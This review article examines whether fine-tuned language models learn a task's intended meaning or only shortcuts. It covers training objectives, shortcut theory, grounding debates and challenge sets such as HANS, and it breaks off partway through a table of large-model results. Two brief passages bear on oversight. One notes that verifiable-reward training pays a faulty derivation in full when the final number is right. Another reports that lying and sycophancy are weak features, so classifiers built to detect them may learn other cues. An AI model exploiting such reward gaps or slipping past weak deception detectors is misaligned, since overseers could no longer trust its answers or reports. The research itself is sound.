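# Do trained language models learn what a task means, or only shortcuts that score well?

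## The question and why a test score cannot settle it

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers adapt the model to a task by training it on examples, such as film reviews with their verdicts, questions with their answers, or search queries with the documents that satisfy them. They hold back some examples, test the trained model on those, and report the share it gets right. A model with a high score may have learned the rule that the task's designers had in mind, or a different rule that gives the same answers on most of the examples. Only inputs on which the two rules disagree can show which one it learned, and an ordinary test may contain few of them.

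### How training fits a model to a task

Pre-training is usually the longest stage. The model processes a very large body of text, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that each token, a word or part of a word, becomes slightly more probable given the tokens before it. The resulting model continues text but does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pre-trained model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. BERT, a 2018 Google model on which much of the early evidence rests, learned to fill in missing words instead.

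Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on prompts paired with answers that the developers supply. It adjusts the weights to make each token of the supplied answer more probable. For a classification task, the answer may be a single label. With BERT, researchers usually add a small classifier on top of the network and train the two together.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model to score answers as people would and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO does without the separate reward model. For any answer $y$ to a given prompt, let $p(y)$ be its probability under the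 model in training and $q(y)$ its probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before this stage. The quantity $g(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ then measures how far training has raised or lowered that answer. With $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The loss depends only on the relative change in the two answers' probabilities, so it can fall even while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

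In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else, and penalized the model for drifting far from the starting model. For school arithmetic problems, the program extracts the final number and compares it with the known solution.

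*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm for turning such rewards into weight changes. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, the rewards provide no training signal.

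Developers commonly combine these methods; *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual ingredients of training after pre-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one fully open case, a 32-billion-parameter model that spent about 47 days in pre-training and related stages, then about 9 days in SFT, DPO and RLVR. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing budget. Still, fine-tuning acts on a model that has already learned a great deal in pre-training, so any rule that fine-tuning appears to teach may have been partly there before.

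None of these objectives directly tests which rule a model uses. SFT and DPO score the probabilities that a model gives to particular answers, and RLVR scores the answers it produces. Two models with identical output probabilities on the training prompts therefore get identical losses or expected rewards, however they compute those outputs. In the arithmetic set-up of *Tulu 3*, a response with a faulty derivation still earns the full reward if its final number is correct.

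### Intended rules and shortcuts

The intended rule is the relation between input and answer that a task's designers want the model to learn. A shortcut is a rule based on a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. The general term "shortcut learning" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper applied the term to several failures that researchers had been describing separately, for instance as dataset bias or as the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its handler.

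Their simplest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. A small network learned to sort them and did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data marks shape as the right rule. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Sorting by location is not a statistical error, and it is a shortcut only relative to what somebody wanted the network to learn.

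An in-distribution test uses new examples sampled in the same way as the training data. New star pictures with the stars in their usual corners are such a test, and all three rules pass it. An out-of-distribution test uses examples sampled differently, so familiar cues may stop working, but some can still work. For example, pictures in a new colour with every star still in its usual corner would be out of distribution, but they would not distinguish a rule based on shape from one based on location.

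The most heavily studied case in language is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not make "The lawyer visited the doctor" true, although both contain the same words. But in many collections of NLI examples, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words usually follows from it, so a model can use word overlap as a cue. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, add three other kinds of cue: single words such as "not" that go with one label, the position of the answer in a passage, and writing style. Sometimes a cue lets a model ignore half of the input. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *Learning Shortcuts*, cite fact-checking classifiers that read only the claim and did about as well as those that also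 read the evidence.

The same problem can arise in ranking and scoring. A dense retriever turns a query and each document into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. A reranker reads the query together with candidate documents and reorders the documents. Either could learn to favour documents that repeat the query's words over ones that answer it usefully, just as a reward model could learn to favour longer responses. More data of the same kind might not help, because it carries the same cue. Scarce data makes the problem worse. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) starts from cases where the few labelled examples fit the intended rule and a misleading one equally well, though a sentence of plain English could distinguish the two.

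### A thousand sentence pairs

Suppose an in-distribution test has 1,000 NLI pairs, each labelled "follows" or "does not follow", and word overlap points to the correct label in 900 of them and the wrong label in the other 100. One model uses only overlap. A second model has learned entailment, the relation the task is about, but gets a random 12% of pairs wrong.

| Model | 900 pairs where overlap is right | 100 pairs where overlap misleads | All 1,000 pairs |
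|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap only | 900 correct (100%) | 0 correct (0%) | 90% |
| Entailment, with 12% random errors | 792 correct (88%) | 88 correct (88%) | 88% |

Anyone choosing by the overall score picks the wrong model. A larger test of the same kind would only make the two-point lead more certain. The shortcut scores higher whenever the share of misleading pairs is smaller than the error rate of the model with the intended rule. For example, a shortcut that fails on one pair in ten outscores a model that has learned the intended rule but errs on one pair in eight.

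A model that mixes the two methods is even harder to spot. If it uses overlap on a random half of the pairs and an imperfect judgment of entailment on the rest, it scores 89% overall and 44% on the pairs where overlap misleads. As the share of pairs judged by overlap goes from none to all, the overall score changes by two points, while accuracy on the misleading pairs changes by 88 points.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found something close to this in real models. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same large NLI collection, varying only the starting weights of the classifier on top and the order of the examples. On in-distribution pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies agreed on about 93% of the labels. On sentences with subject and object swapped, as in the doctor and lawyer example, taken from a challenge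 set called HANS, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Even the best copy had hardly mastered the construction, so the models did not divide neatly into those with the rule and those without. But models with near-identical scores can behave very differently, and a single training run is a poor guide to what a training method produces.

A challenge set is a collection of test examples built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The 100 misleading pairs would make a small one. A contrast pair is two nearly identical inputs whose small difference changes the correct answer, which applies the same idea to one item at a time.

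### Three things "understanding" can mean

If a model also does well on the misleading pairs, whether it has "grounded semantic understanding" depends on which of three claims we mean by the phrase.

In the weakest sense, a model has learned what a task means if its answers change when the meaning changes and stay the same when it does not. Swapping "doctor" and "lawyer" in the hypothesis should change the answer, and replacing "doctor" with "physician" in both sentences should not. Researchers can check this behaviour without examining the model's internals. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2025) measures how far a system's interpretation moves under a stated change, and it checks new combinations of symbols separately. They had reason to check these separately because an agent in their toy grid world interpreted each symbol accurately but failed on a combination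 they had withheld.

A stronger claim is that the model has an internal representation of the relevant property, such as who visited whom, and that this representation causes the answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) stress in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that correlation is not enough to establish this. Their main example is a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. When researchers forced this pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, so the pattern can drive the output. This doesn't show whether it does so at ordinary strength. For such cases, Quigley and Maynard propose a more direct test, which compares the model's success with the mechanism on and with it off.

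The third claim is that the model's words connect to things in the world. How a word like "cat" can be about cats is called the symbol-grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with the philosopher Stevan Harnad's example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, and describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read. Even if a model answered every NLI pair correctly and researchers could trace the reasons inside it, that dispute could remain unresolved. Experiments on shortcuts mostly address behaviour and internal causes.

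### What each kind of evidence could establish

Many of the experiments use a planted cue, a shortcut that the experimenters put into the training data to measure how much the model relies on it. Others look at activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to test what information they hold. In a causal intervention, the experimenters change the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

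| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Work out which rule a training algorithm reaches when several fit the data | Which rule to expect, under stated assumptions |
| Altered inputs | Use challenge sets and contrast pairs | Reliance on a particular cue, or its absence for the cues tested |
| Altered instructions and training examples | Make them irrelevant, misleading or wrong | Whether their content affects the answers |
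| Probes | Read a property off the activations | Presence of the information, not its use |
| Causal interventions | Change activations and compare answers | Contribution of an internal state to the answer |
| Controlled comparisons of training | Train one starting model in several ways, often with a planted cue | Effect of the training method on reliance on the cue |
| A live system | Examine a model in everyday use | Whether laboratory effects appear with real users and data |

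Geirhos and colleagues borrow a maxim from the animal psychologist Lloyd Morgan and advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain the result just as well. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the network has the ability, which is a sensible default when a test score is the only evidence. But it can mislead once a shortcut has been found. Beckmann and Queloz argue that crude heuristics and more general mechanisms coexist in the same model, so finding a shortcut does not rule out a more general mechanism.

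*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares how accurately models answer questions about a video when they are given the video and when they are given only the text of the question and answers. On one benchmark, SSv2, fine-tuning widened the gap between the two, so the model drew more from the video even though it had also picked up a textual shortcut. On another, Perception Test, text-only accuracy rose by 17 points while accuracy with the video stayed exactly the same. The shortcut had replaced part of the model's use of the video without changing its test score.

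## Theory: which rule training tends to pick

Some researchers hold that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. If they are right, the choice between intended rules and shortcuts matters less, because even a model with perfect scores would understand nothing. Their argument depends on how they define meaning, and it applies better to pre-training than to fine-tuning. The behaviour of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to lower its error) gives a more specific reason to expect shortcuts in fine-tuning.

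### Whether text alone can teach meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as the relation between a piece of language and the speaker's communicative intent, or what the speaker wants to get across. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. Bender and Koller argue that a system given only text cannot learn this relation, however much text it gets, because text contains only the words.

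They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply "Cool idea, great job!", a reply that often followed similar messages. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help.

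The story contains two claims. The first is that the octopus's words have no connection to the world, since it could not pick out a coconut if it saw one. The second is that, without that connection, the octopus will sooner or later give itself away. This prediction has held up poorly. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" But Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that later models often gave plausible replies to questions about coconut catapults. They retell the story with an octopus that the islanders may never detect, which leaves only the first claim.

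Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. One objection is that such code includes unit tests, which state what value an expression should have. For example, a test may assert that x equals 3 after a line that sets x to 3. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much an ideal learner could learn about meaning from such assertions.

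Their learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions $e$ and $e'$ have the same value in a context $\kappa$. From the answers, a program $\mu$ builds a representation of each expression. A second program $\delta$, with no access to the oracle, must then tell from the representations whether the values match. The learner succeeds if, for all valid expressions and contexts,

$$[\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \iff \delta(\mu(e), \mu(e') \mid \kappa)$$

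where $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]$ is the value of $e$ in $\kappa$. Of the senses of "understanding" set out earlier, this comes closest to having the right internal representation. It requires no contact with the world.

If each expression keeps the same value wherever it is valid, as in plain arithmetic, the learner can succeed by going through all possible strings in a fixed order and stopping at the first one that the oracle marks as equal to the given expression. "2+2" and "4" lead to the same string, so that string's position in the list can represent both.

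The learner can fail when the value of an expression depends on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programming languages, each with a hidden number $M$ that may be infinite. A function returns whether $n$ is less than $M$, and the learner has to determine when its output equals "true". Suppose $M$ is infinite and the learner checks values of $n$ up to 1,000, getting the answer "equal" each time. It would have got the same answers if $M$ were 1,001, so it builds the same representations in both cases. Yet from $n = 1{,}001$ upwards the function is true in one language and false in the other. No finite number of questions can rule out this error, because there is always a larger finite $M$ that fits the answers.

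The proof assumes that $M$ is unknown and that the learner must make no mistakes, however large the context. With an upper limit on $n$, the learner could find $M$ quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder than code, but prove nothing about it. A model that errs only on numbers larger than any it has checked is much less worrying than one that misreads ordinary sentences because they share words.

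Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition of meaning instead. Many meaningful expressions, such as "aphid-sized accordion", refer to nothing. Even "postage stamp" does not get its meaning from the stamps people have seen, since a stamp could be made of glass, exist only online or be larger than a house. Something is a stamp because of its role, which is to be bought and attached to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. On this view, the meaning of a concept lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, and text carries a lot of information about those relations. Piantadosi and Hill cite a text-only model that recovered much of the geometry of colour space. They regard reference as one optional part of meaning, so the octopus has an incomplete concept of a coconut rather than none. They conclude that only examining a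 model's internal states could show which meanings it has.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference matters and argue that a language model's internal states can refer to things in the world. Their 2026 summary of the argument gives two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long chain of intermediaries, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful. Text meets the first condition because people who perceive the world write it. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy can meet the second, since it preserves states that help the model give true answers. More tentatively, they suggest that training to predict text may sometimes be enough, as when a model trained on the moves of a board game comes to track the position on the board. They consider cameras and robot bodies neither necessary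 nor sufficient for reference.

This account defends the connection between words and the world, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that it doesn't establish understanding. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the problem is still unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the summary, objected that engineers also select the internal states of a simple feedback controller because they guide successful behaviour, so devices that few people would credit with meaning may meet the conditions. For models with shortcuts, the account also implies that if fine-tuning preserved a state because it tracked word overlap, that state would represent word overlap, even if the designers hoped it represented entailment.

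Researchers disagree about whether training on text alone can give a model some real understanding of language. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half thought it could. But most experiments on shortcuts do not depend on the answer. Bender and Koller say that their argument does not apply to models trained further on tasks such as reading comprehension, because the labels supply information about meaning. They allow that a model might learn some of this information, but cite BERT's reliance on word overlap as a warning. Whether fine-tuning teaches the intended rule then depends on the data and on how training uses it.

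### How gradient descent can favour a shortcut

Gradient descent can pick the shortcut even when the intended rule fits the data perfectly and the model can easily express it. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is enough to show this. Suppose each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two features. The core feature $x_1$ always equals the label. The shortcut feature $x_2$ is three times as large but less reliable, equaling $3y$ in 95% of examples and $-3y$ in the other 5%.

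The model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts the sign of the result. Training minimises the average of

$$\log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad m = y\,(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$$

The margin $m$ is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. A rule with $w_2 = 0$ and any positive $w_1$ gets every example right.

Training starts with both weights at zero. Gradient descent first moves each weight in proportion to half the average of $y$ times the feature, which is $\tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5$ for the core feature and $\tfrac12 \times 3 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 1.35$ for the shortcut. The shortcut's weight therefore grows 2.7 times as fast at first.

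With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step gives $w_1 = 0.05$ and $w_2 = 0.135$. Where the cue points to the correct label, the margin is $0.05 + 3 \times 0.135 = 0.455$. Where it misleads, the margin is $0.05 - 3 \times 0.135 = -0.355$. The model gets 95% of examples right and every misleading one wrong, the same result as a model that had only the shortcut.

The shortcut's effect on the output after one step grows with the square of its size, because a larger feature gets a larger gradient and each unit of its weight also changes the output more. If the shortcut has size $s$, the margin on misleading examples after that step is proportional to $1 - 0.9s^2$, which is negative for any $s$ above about 1.05. A cue that is wrong one time in twenty can therefore outweigh a perfect one if it is only slightly larger.

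### What longer training changes

In this case, training eventually stops favoring the shortcut. An example's influence on the weights shrinks as its margin grows, so the 95% of examples that the model gets right lose most of their influence, while the misleading ones keep theirs. Gradient descent on the whole data set, again with a learning rate of 0.1, goes roughly as follows.

| Steps | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Margin where the cue misleads |
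|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.59 | −1.5 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.79 | −1.7 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 0.74 | −1.2 |
| 200 | 1.69 | 0.64 | −0.2 |
| 300 | 2.14 | 0.58 | +0.4 |

Accuracy stays at 95% for about 230 steps, then jumps to 100%. The core weight rises throughout those steps, but this progress doesn't show in the accuracy until the jump.

The end point follows from a standard result about logistic regression. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, then with long training the direction of the weights approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. This solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. Here the smallest margin is $w_1 - 3|w_2|$. Any weight on the shortcut reduces it, so the maximum-margin solution uses only the core feature. During training, the shortcut's weight levels off near 0.49 while the core weight keeps growing,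 so the shortcut's relative influence shrinks towards zero.

None of this has to happen in a large model, partly because the recovery depends entirely on the 5% of examples that are misleading. If the cue is right in every training example, the smallest margin becomes $w_1 + 3w_2$, and the best direction gives the shortcut three times the core feature's weight. More training then leads the model to rely mainly on the shortcut, with no later recovery.

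A large model may be able to memorise the exceptions in its training data and still rely on the shortcut. Suppose there are 100 training examples, five of them misleading, and each of the 100 has an extra feature of size 10 that no other example shares, like a name that occurs in only one sentence. The maximum-margin solution then gives the core and shortcut features weights of about 0.21 each and uses the private features to correct the five exceptions. New examples do not share those private features, so the margin is negative whenever the shortcut misleads, at roughly $0.21 - 3 \times 0.21$. The model scores 100% in training and about 95% on new examples with the same mix, but fails on every new misleading one.

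Logistic regression is also given both features, whereas a neural network has to compute them from the text. Whether two sentences share words is much easier to compute than whether one follows from the other. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple predictive features first and keep relying on them, even when a more complex feature predicts as well or better. Researchers call this simplicity bias. Fine-tuning often stops after a few passes through the data, possibly long before the exceptions have had much effect.

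Pre-training changes which features are easy to learn. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, build this into a theory of how a strong pre-trained model learns from a weaker model's labels. They assume that the strong model separates the core feature from the misleading one better than the weak model does. Yet even with unlimited labels, the strong model can fail to improve on its teacher if exceptions to the usual pattern are more common in one model's training data than in the other's. For models like BERT that learn by filling in missing words, *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) offers a theoretical reason for some optimism. If such a model perfectly predicts one part of the input from another, its prediction preserves all the information that the second part carries about the first. A classifier may then use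 that prediction as an easier substitute for a feature that would be hard to learn directly.

### Predicting which feature wins

The logistic example suggests that which rule a model learns should depend on how easily it can extract each feature and how many training examples contradict the shortcut. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They began with a puzzle about BERT, which relied on word overlap in NLI even though it seemed to have both the information and the training examples it needed to learn a better rule. In its training data, 10% of the examples with overlapping words contradicted the overlap rule, and other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from its activations with over 90% accuracy.

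Researchers have measured how easily a model can extract a feature by training a classifier to detect it and calculating how many bits it would take to transmit the feature's values with the classifier's help. This number, the minimum description length, is lower when the classifier needs fewer examples to become accurate, so it can differ between two features that a classifier eventually detects equally well.

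The first experiments used sequences of ten numbers and a small network without pre-training. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the intended rule was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network learned it perfectly even when only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. Another intended rule, that the first and last numbers match, took about 1,000 times as many bits to extract as the shortcut. The network kept failing on this rule even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

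Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pre-trained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 combinations of intended rule and shortcut. In one combination, the verb had to agree with its subject, but in most training sentences the noun just before the verb also predicted the answer. The easier the intended rule was to extract relative to the shortcut, the better the model did on a test that included sentences where the shortcut failed. They report rank correlations between this relative ease and test performance of 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa (a BERT variant with more pre-training), 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. The correlation was 0.14 for a network that had only pre-trained word vectors. On most tasks, half the examples had to contradict the shortcut before that network learned the rule.

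This partly resolves the BERT puzzle. A model's activations can contain a feature that the model still doesn't use after fine-tuning, because another cue is easier to extract. The evidence is correlational, however, because Lovering and colleagues did not test whether making a feature easier to extract leads the model to use it more. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the idea to reinforcement learning and, as its title indicates, found a similar preference.

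*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) studied how pre-training creates such preferences. It first checked that each version of RoBERTa could represent both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, then fine-tuned the models on sentences that fitted both rules equally well. The models learned to represent grammatical features early in pre-training but came to prefer them only after training on far more data.

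A 2026 study turned these preferences into a score for each feature, called "feature strength". It used 37 two-valued features of short passages, ranging from language and capital letters to sycophancy and lying. Each contest paired two features that were perfectly correlated in the training data. For example, a model learned to separate Spanish passages containing code from English passages of prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it classified the passages by language rather than by whether they contained code. The main experiments covered 1,326 such contests with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and included both fine-tuned classifiers and probes on the model's activations.

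As with chess ratings, the gap between two features' scores predicts which one wins and by how much. When the study left out one pair at a time and predicted its winner from the rest, it was right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language, were among the strongest. Lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest, so a classifier trained to detect them may learn a stronger feature instead. The results are less certain than these percentages suggest, because AI tools did much of the coding without a detailed human review. The write-up gives its overall story about an 80% chance of being correct.

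Exceptions helped here too, but their effect depended on their number, not their share of the data. Lovering and colleagues could not have separated the two in their experiments with number sequences, because all the training sets were the same size. The 2026 study also added a whole group of exceptions to training, such as English code labelled as code, and tested the model on the one combination it still had not seen. The model followed the intended feature in 69% of cases. Most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying, where the competing cue was far stronger.

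The study also tested prompts that told the model which distinction to use. One asked it to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt of the same form, naming a feature moved the fine-tuned classifier towards it in the large majority of cases, and usually helped when the classifier had been favouring another feature. Naming a feature hardly affected probes trained on the average activation across the passage, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it. The instruction seems to change which information the model uses for its answer without much changing how it represents the passage. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B, naming also worked well for lying, one of the weakest features in the small model.

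## Challenge sets and altered inputs in text classification

Theory predicts that models will learn shortcuts whenever an easy cue is available alongside a rule that is harder to extract. To test whether models trained on ordinary text rely on shortcuts, researchers alter the inputs and observe whether and how the answers change. Most of this work uses one of four designs.

| Design | Example | Sign of a shortcut |
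|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | Show the hypothesis "Nobody is outside" and hide its premise | The model still does better than guessing |
| Challenge set | Ask whether "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" makes "The actor encouraged the lawyer" true | The model answers yes |
| Contrast pair | Change a review from "slow but never dull" to "slow and often dull" | The model gives both the same verdict |
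| Edit that keeps the meaning | Add "and green is not red" to the end of a hypothesis | The answer changes |

Contrast pairs and meaning-preserving edits together test understanding in the behavioural sense.

### Guessing from half the input

In 2018 two groups found that simple classifiers could often predict whether a hypothesis follows from a premise when given only the hypothesis, which should not be possible. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues reported about 69% accuracy on SNLI, a collection built on image captions. Always choosing the most common of SNLI's three labels gives 34%. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues reported 67% on SNLI and 53% on MNLI, a newer collection that covers more kinds of text.

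The cues came from the crowd workers who wrote the examples. They read a sentence and had to write one hypothesis that was true, one that might be true and one that was false. Many wrote the false one by negating something, so words like "nobody" and "never" became signs of a contradiction.

A result like this shows that the data contain a shortcut, but a model that sees both sentences may still ignore it. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tests whether a model relies on such shortcuts. In its task, a model reads a claim and a reason, then picks the assumption that connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

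BERT reached 77% on this task, three points below untrained people. But it still reached 71% when it saw only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason. The word "not" explained part of this. It appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of the items, and in those items the assumption with "not" was correct 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then added a mirror image of every item, with the claim negated and the other assumption correct, so that each word appeared equally often in right and wrong assumptions. BERT's accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, which showed that its earlier score had come almost entirely from word cues.

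A model that succeeds on half the input may instead be using knowledge it already has, not a cue in the wording. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) hid the evidence passages from six models answering yes/no questions about biomedicine. The models kept 64–89% of their advantage over guessing. A classifier trained only on the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models were most likely drawing on biomedical knowledge.

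### Sentences where word overlap misleads

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS, the challenge set with the doctor and the lawyer, for *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It tests three rules that work on most MNLI pairs:

- **Lexical overlap:** accept any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. This fails when subject and object trade places.
- **Subsequence:** accept any unbroken run of words from the premise. "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" contains "the senators contacted the artists", which does not follow.
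- **Constituent:** accept any complete clause or phrase in the premise. "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" contains "the actor slept", which does not follow either.

The shortcut rules give the right answer for half of the 30,000 HANS pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Models fine-tuned on MNLI did very badly on the misleading half, and recent reruns had similar results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned BERT five times, and it averaged 84.3% on MNLI, 97.7% on the HANS pairs where the rules work and 32.4% on those where they mislead. A rerun in *UNMASK* (2026) reached nearly the same MNLI score but averaged only 9.5% on the misleading lexical-overlap pairs, with variation between runs about as large as that average.

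Delbari and Pilehvar dispute the usual reading of these scores. They froze BERT's encoder, the network that turns a sentence pair into a vector, and replaced the original classifier with a new linear one trained on HANS pairs. The new classifier was right on 95.6% of pairs it had not seen, against 56.2% when they shuffled the labels. A new linear classifier worked almost equally well on two copies of BERT that had scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS as a whole. On this view, the encoder's vectors contain the information needed for the task, but the original classifier draws its boundary in the wrong place.

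Delbari and Pilehvar also tried to remove the cue by cutting MNLI down until all three labels were equally common at every level of word overlap. They then fine-tuned BERT again. Accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 32.4% to 48.8%, but accuracy on the others fell from 97.7% to 79.1%, so the overall score fell slightly. They conclude that overlap cannot be the main cause of the failure.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. The 16-point gain suggests that the cue caused some of the errors, even if part of the gain came from the retrained model answering "follows" less often. The reduced training set was also 40% smaller. The new linear classifier was trained on labelled HANS pairs, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had generated from templates, so it may have learned the sentence patterns that go with each label instead of entailment. Testing it on templates it had never seen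 would help show which it learned.

Still, the result fits the earlier finding that BERT can encode a feature without using it, and it is a good reason not to infer from a wrong answer alone that a model lacks knowledge. But the result didn't hold when Delbari and Pilehvar ran the same check on paraphrase detection. There, the new classifier scored 61.4%, barely more than the 57.2% it scored with shuffled labels.

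### Contrast sets

Template sentences about lawyers and senators look very different from most of MNLI, so a model may fail on them partly because they are unfamiliar. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to reduce this problem in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts on ten existing datasets edited real test items by hand, usually just enough to change the correct answer, and left the rest of each item unchanged.

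Models scored lower on the edited items in every kind of task, by up to about 25 points. The experts did not choose their edits to fool any particular model, so that kind of selection does not explain the drop.

Average accuracy can hide how badly a model handles edited inputs. A model that ignores the edited words gives both members of a pair the same answer, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50%. Gardner and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model got every version of an item right, a measure on which this model scores zero.

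Dataset builders have since started to run such checks before release. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a collection about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule that uses only the number of words the two sentences share. The rule got 57% of the unfiltered pairs right, and 40% of the hard set that remained after filtering.

### Larger models on the old tests

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested large language models on HANS without fine-tuning them for the task. The table gives rounded percentages. In each HANS column, the first number is accuracy where the rule works and the second is accuracy where it fails.

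| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86 | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76 | 81 / 98 | 89 / 49 | 78 / 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 | 54 / 96 | 58 / 74 | 49 / 76 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54 | 99 / 42 | 100 / 6 | 96 / 1 |

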